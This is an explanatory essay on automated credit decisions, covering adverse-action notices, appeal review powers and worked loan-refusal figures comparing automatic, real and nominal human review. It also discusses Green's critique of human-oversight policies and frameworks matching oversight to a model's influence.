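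A lender that buys its score also needs enough information from the bureau to state accurate reasons. Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, may require the notice to include the score and the key factors that lowered it. Under the commentary on Regulation B, a list of those key factors doesn't replace the lender's own reasons for refusing the loan. A lender should generate its reasons from the model and file it actually used, since a menu of standard reasons can be wrong, as Earnest's allegedly was.

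The American duty covers more decisions than the European one but requires less explanation. It applies to every refusal, so applicants don't have to prove that a machine decided, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against them. A notice that cites "length of employment" is specific enough, even if it doesn't tell the applicant how much longer they would have needed to stay in the job. An explanation of the kind the CJEU suggested would include that information.

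### What a reviewer on appeal must see and change

US federal law gives people no general right to have a person reconsider a refused loan, although they can dispute errors in their credit reports. EU and British law let applicants contest certain decisions. In some cases, California doesn't require a business to offer an opt-out if applicants can appeal to a human reviewer who must consider what they submit and can overturn the decision. These rights do little for applicants if the reviewer sees the same information as the first employee and has no more power to change the result.

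Suppose two applicants for the $10,000 loan are refused because their predicted default risk is 12% and the cut-off is 10%. The first shows that a $4,000 debt on the credit report belongs to someone else with the same name. The reviewer removes the debt and reruns the model, and the predicted risk falls to 9%, so the applicant qualifies. The second shows that all the late payments happened during an illness that is now over. Rerunning the model leaves the risk at 12%, because its data have no entry for a recovery.

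A reviewer therefore needs the power to correct data and recalculate the score, and also the power to override it. Without the power to override, the reviewer has to refuse the second applicant. A reviewer who can only override can approve the first applicant as an exception, but the incorrect debt stays on the record and will count against that person at the next lender. If the error came from a bureau, the reviewer should also send the correction there.

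To use these powers well, the reviewer has to see:

- the data that the model used and where each item came from;
- the score that the lender actually relied on, with the factors that lowered it most;
- the cut-off or knockout rule that applied on that day;
- the first employee's notes and reasons;
- everything that the applicant has sent in, including anything that arrived after the refusal.

The second item can be difficult when the score comes from outside. The invented lender's staff may know only that the bureau gave someone a low score, the gap in protection that worried the CJEU. The lender should insist on a contract that requires the bureau to give reviewers the main factors for each score and a named contact who can answer questions.

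Knockout rules need their own route of appeal. A reviewer may not be able to waive a legal minimum age, but can check whether the lender recorded the applicant's date of birth correctly. If the lender set its own rule, such as a minimum income of $20,000, it should decide in advance who may make an exception, so that an appeal can do more than confirm that the rule exists.

The reviewer should not be the person who confirmed the original refusal, and should read the applicant's statement before looking at the score. The lender should give the applicant reasons that respond to the appeal. If the lender answers the hospital letters with a second copy of the first notice, the applicant still doesn't know whether anyone has considered them.

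## How a model's role changes the justification it needs

Most laws on automated decisions ask less of an institution when a person has really considered the case. A moral argument supports this: the more a model decides, the stronger the justification it needs. If the argument is right, a lender could reasonably show its underwriters a score that would be too inaccurate to refuse anyone automatically. It has three premises:

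1. An institution that refuses someone something important owes that person a justification.
2. The justification must rest on the reasons that really produced the refusal.
3. The more a model's output serves as the reason (its normative weight), the more of the justification depends on the model.

On this argument, the more normative weight a model has, the more accurate, fair, understandable and open to challenge it must be.

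### Whether the premises hold

The first premise depends on what the person stands to lose. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's book on fairness in machine learning, gives card fraud as a low-stakes case. American law generally limits a cardholder's loss to $50, so the bank pays for most of its model's errors and can choose the model on cost alone. An applicant who is refused a loan can lose far more. The law does not generally require private lenders to reason well, but the chapter points out that few people would tolerate a lender that decided by tossing a coin, even if applicants could go elsewhere.

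They also imagine a coach who picks a running team by the colour of the runners' shoes. The coach applies the rule consistently, but a runner who is left out has been given no good reason. The example supports the second premise, because a lender that reaches the right answer for a bad reason also has no good reason to give the applicant.

The third premise holds best for accuracy, since reviewers who know things the model doesn't can correct some of its errors. It holds for fairness only if they correct those errors evenly across groups. If staff question bad scores for one group and accept them for another, a model can do more harm as advice than as an automatic rule.

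Using a score only as advice may not reduce the need for intelligibility. When software refuses an applicant, the applicant needs to understand the score. When an underwriter decides instead, the applicant needs to understand the underwriter's reasons, and the underwriter needs to know when to doubt the score.

Openness to challenge seems to matter more as the model determines more of the outcome. Barocas and colleagues describe an automated system that decided whether ill people qualified for a state-funded carer. One question was about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee. Anyone who could look beyond the form would have seen the mistake, but the software had no field for it.

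### When people accept a prediction as a reason

People may object to the data a model uses even when the model is accurate. In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat (2021) surveyed 1,095 American adults about 16 kinds of data that a lender might use to set interest rates or refuse loans, and 16 that a car insurer might use. Respondents were told that the company's analysis had found each kind of data to be predictive, but they still drew strong moral distinctions, and sometimes rated data about people's behaviour no more favourably than race or sex. Their explanations focused on whether the data had a logical connection to the outcome, and whether the company was grouping together people who deserved different treatment.

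Kiviat's *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019) had found something similar in American policymakers' debates about using credit scores to price car insurance. Policymakers objected when a score seemed to hold people responsible for things that weren't their fault. According to a summary by The Society Pages, a sociology website, they wanted to protect people whose credit had suffered after events such as the death of a spouse or child. Publishing the formula would not have satisfied them, because they weren't objecting to the scores being mysterious.

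This adds another requirement, that the facts behind a score be an acceptable basis for treating someone worse. This requirement also becomes stricter as the model has more influence over the decision. An underwriter can disregard a low score that followed a bereavement, but an automatic rule needs a written exception. Kiviat's survey didn't directly test the effect of the model's influence, because respondents judged the data and not who made the final decision.

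People's acceptance of a model is also an imperfect guide to whether its use is justified. The Society Pages asks who will be protected if predictions seem unfair only when they harm "good" people. An applicant who missed payments through carelessness still has a claim to an accurate score.

### One model in three processes

Suppose 10,000 people apply for the $10,000 loan, of whom 9,000 would repay and 1,000 would default. The model fails 1,000 of them: 550 who would default and 450 who would repay. Its false refusal rate is therefore 5% (450 out of 9,000), but 45% of the people who fail would have repaid (450 out of 1,000).

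The lender can use this model in three ways. It can refuse everyone who fails. It can have trained staff read each failing applicant's file, gather evidence and decide. Or it can have staff glance at the score and confirm all but 20 of the refusals, with those 20 chosen more or less at random. Suppose the staff who review the files carefully approve 180 of the 450 applicants who would repay and 11 of the 550 who would default.

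| | Automatic refusal | Real review | Nominal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals reversed | 0 | 191 | 20 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 450 | 270 | 441 |
| False refusal rate of the whole process | 5% | 3% | 4.9% |
| Change in profit, before staff costs | $0 | +$48,600 | −$54,000 |

Real review costs $30,000 at $30 a file and still leaves the lender $18,600 better off. With nominal review, the lender approves as many defaulters as with real review but finds only 9 of the good borrowers.

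Suppose the lender has decided that it can't defend a false refusal rate above 4%. The model then fails that standard when its refusals are automatic and meets it with real review, as the argument predicts. With nominal review it fails again, even though an employee makes every final decision. Nobody has a formula for setting that limit. Barocas and colleagues ask how accurate a model must be to justify its use and conclude that the question has no easy answer. They add that even the best possible accuracy is little comfort to the people a model gets wrong.

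The averages can also hide unfairness. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,000 good borrowers are self-employed, and the model refuses 200 of them (20%) but only 250 of the other 8,000 (about 3%). Careful staff reverse 180 of these 450 refusals. If 140 of the 180 people are self-employed, the refusal rates fall to 6% for the self-employed and 2.6% for the others. If only 20 are self-employed, the rates fall to 18% and 1.1%. The overall false refusal rate is 3% in both cases, so a lender that relies on review to make a model fair has to check whose refusals the staff reverse.

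### Advice that staff never reject

Calling a score advice changes nothing if staff almost never depart from it, as in the nominal review. A model's weight depends on how much its score affects decisions, whatever the policy calls it. A lender can measure that effect by hiding the score on some files and comparing those decisions with the ones staff make when they see it.

Staff who rarely depart from the score may still have read every file and agreed with the score. If so, they can give the applicant their own reasons, which the lender can defend even if the model turns out to be flawed.

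*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes a formation–authorisation gap, in which the person with the power to approve a decision lacks the grounds that would justify approving it. For example, an analyst may write a careful assessment, an AI system may summarise it accurately, and a manager may turn the summary into a briefing that an executive approves. Nobody makes an obvious error, but the doubts and assumptions in the original assessment may be lost along the way.

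Similarly, a model may estimate a loan applicant's risk of default at 12% from only four months of credit history, with a wide margin of error, while the employee's screen shows only "refuse". The employee authorises the refusal without being able to defend it.

Hill offers a theory about executives and no new data, but the theory implies that a reviewer of an opaque model doesn't need to know how every variable works. The gap can be small if the reviewer can see how well the model has performed, where it is weak and how uncertain this estimate is.

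### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches depend on people being able to catch a model's errors, when most studies suggest that people override models badly and that explanations don't help.

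If so, the promise of oversight makes a poor model look safe. Green's example is a case in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in sentencing. The court had doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It also upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this, because a score is useless unless it is allowed to change sentences, and then it has to be good enough to do so.

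Human oversight can also shift blame for a system's errors onto the people overseeing it. Police in Detroit arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the detective and a commanding officer were disciplined. Green accepts that the investigators should have done better but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible, because they chose to use the system.

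Some of the evidence is more favorable to reviewers than Green's survey of it suggests. For example, child protection workers in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores. But Green's argument requires only that reviewers sometimes fail, because then an institution can't treat their presence as proof that a model is safe.

This is compatible with the argument about normative weight, provided the institution gives a model credit only for oversight that it has tested. The lender in the example could claim the 3% false refusal rate only after checking a random sample of the applicants its staff would refuse. Green recommends something similar for governments. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show that the planned oversight works, and the public or an elected body would then have to approve. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that developers should have to show that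 using a predictive tool to make decisions isn't harmful. When a lender buys a score, the lender and the developer should probably share that burden, since the developer knows the model and only the lender knows what role it will play.

Green goes too far in saying that officials should improve or stop using an algorithm if they don't trust it without a significant number of overrides. That advice is right when the overrides make up for a badly built model. In the loan example, though, staff reverse 19% of refusals mainly because of facts that no credit file contains, and dropping the model wouldn't supply those facts.

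Even a score used only as advice needs to meet a minimum standard, because one that is barely better than chance will mislead some reviewers and help almost nobody. Good oversight also cannot justify a use that is wrong in itself, which is how Green regards police facial recognition.

Blame for a decision should fall on the people who controlled how it was made. In the nominal review, staff saw only a score and had no time to look further, so the managers who designed the process are responsible for the 441 wrong refusals.

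### Discretion needs its own justification

Reducing a model's weight in a decision gives more weight to the reviewer's judgment. With real review, 270 good borrowers are still refused, and each of them can ask why 180 others whose scores also failed got a loan. Automatic refusal doesn't raise that question, because everybody with the same score gets the same answer.

Barocas and colleagues, drawing on Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, distinguish two ways a decision can be arbitrary. The institution may apply its rules inconsistently, or the rules may have no good reason behind them. Automation fixes the inconsistency but can leave unjustified rules in place. Discretion lets staff notice when a rule makes no sense for a particular case, but it risks inconsistency.

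Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, describes research on landlords by Kiviat, Greene and Yoon in which both effects appear. Landlords who looked at an applicant as a whole were more likely to forgive even serious-looking criminal histories than those who used screening algorithms. But they did so ad hoc, by imagining what might have happened in that person's life, so a less imaginative landlord might not have forgiven the same record.

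The best argument for discretion is that people with the same score aren't always alike. If one applicant missed payments during an illness and another stopped paying while able to pay, a rule that refuses both applies the score consistently but ignores why they missed payments, which matters more. Discretion is justified when staff respond to such differences and would treat later applicants in similar circumstances the same way.

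Staff therefore have to record their reasons, and someone has to compare those reasons across cases. Barocas and colleagues quote the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that institutions demand reasons from people because human thinking is hidden and prone to bias. The underwriter's stated reason may not fully describe how they decided, but the next applicant can cite it.

This reply implies that using a model only for advice still requires a lot of justification. A lender that moves from automatic refusal to real review can use a less accurate model, but it has to justify each of its 191 approvals and 809 refusals individually. If its staff have no information beyond the score, they have no other differences between applicants to respond to, and automatic refusal is easier to defend than their discretion.

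### One score at every lender

Suppose the 9,000 good borrowers each apply to five lenders that use the same score and cut-off. If all five automatically refuse anyone below the cut-off, the same 450 good borrowers can't borrow from any of them. If the lenders instead used five models whose errors were independent, each with a false refusal rate of 5%, a good borrower's chance of being refused by all five would be about 1 in 3 million. In practice the models would share some errors, because a debt listed by mistake on a credit report lowers every score based on that report.

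Now suppose each of the five lenders reviews its 450 refusals properly and reverses 40% of them, so that none relies wholly on the score. If their decisions were independent, all five would still refuse about 35 people. If they all accept the same kinds of evidence, that number could be as high as 270. Each lender could truthfully say that its own staff made the decision, even though the score had marked those people for refusal at all five.

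Most of the 550 should be refused everywhere because they couldn't repay any lender, but that doesn't help the borrowers whom the score gets wrong. Lenders have different cut-offs, so one that charges more may accept someone the others refuse. But Citron and Pasquale (2014) warn in *The Scored Society* that a score can then cause the trouble it predicts. A low score makes credit more expensive, which makes the loan harder to repay and may lower the score further.

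A better reply is to measure the score's weight across the whole market as well as at each lender. Citron and Pasquale argue that fairness requirements for scores should reflect "their centrality in people's lives". In their view, private scorers exercise something close to a government's power when they decide who deserves credit. Governments have to meet higher standards of reasoning partly because people can't take their case to another government. An applicant is in a similar position when every lender uses the same score.

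They would therefore borrow from due process, the legal principle that a government must give people notice and a fair hearing before it acts against them. Citron had already applied it to automated government decisions in *Technological Due Process* (2008). For credit scores, they propose that:

- regulators get full access to scoring systems so that they can test them for bias and arbitrary results;
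- each system keep an audit trail of the inferences behind a score;
- people be able to challenge a score that harms them;
- people be able to see how a change, such as paying an overdue bill, would affect their score.

Citron and Pasquale don't claim American law already requires this, since credit bureaus aren't part of the government. The EU's SCHUFA judgment goes part of the way by making a bureau answerable for its score when lenders draw strongly on it. A single lender can't fix the problem, but it can help by basing its second look on information the shared score doesn't use, such as bank statements or rent payments.

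### Matching oversight to influence and consequences

Several frameworks try to turn these ideas into a procedure. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, rate a system by how much it influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. They adapted their grid from an engineering standard:

| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
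| High influence | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Medium influence | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| Low influence | Low | Low-medium | Medium |

When the risk is high, a person must keep the main authority and use the model only as support ("human-in-command"). When the risk is medium to medium-high, a person must approve the model's output before it takes effect ("human-in-the-loop"). When the risk is lower, the model can act alone while someone monitors it ("human-on-the-loop").

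Kandikatla and Radeljić aren't consistent about loans. In one passage they say credit approval typically needs a human in the loop, but in a worked example they rate a bank loan as high risk and say it needs a human in command. The harms they list in that example, such as financial losses and regulatory penalties, fall mostly on the bank, but a rating meant to justify refusals should count what the applicant loses.

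The grid is also partly circular. If a bank follows the advice and gives its loan officers real authority, the model's influence falls to medium and the risk to medium-high, so the grid requires only the lighter kind of oversight. If the bank then relaxes its oversight, the model's influence rises again. To avoid this, the bank should rate the process it intends to run, including the review, and keep that review for as long as it relies on the rating.

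Green bases a model's role on how trustworthy the model is and how much discretion the decision needs. A trustworthy model can make most decisions that need little discretion, and Green warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. An untrustworthy model should have no part in decisions that need a lot of discretion. In the remaining cases, people should decide, with help from the model only if rigorous research shows that it improves their decisions.

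Canada's rule for federal agencies, as Green describes its 2021 version, is based mainly on a decision's consequences. If the impact is likely to be high or very high, a person must make the final decision. That protects people from fully automatic refusals, but an agency might still comply if its staff confirm every output.

Green's approach is the most useful for a lender because it includes more human involvement as only one possible remedy. If a model has too much influence for its quality, the lender needs to either reduce that influence or improve the model. Which is cheaper depends on what the reviewers know.
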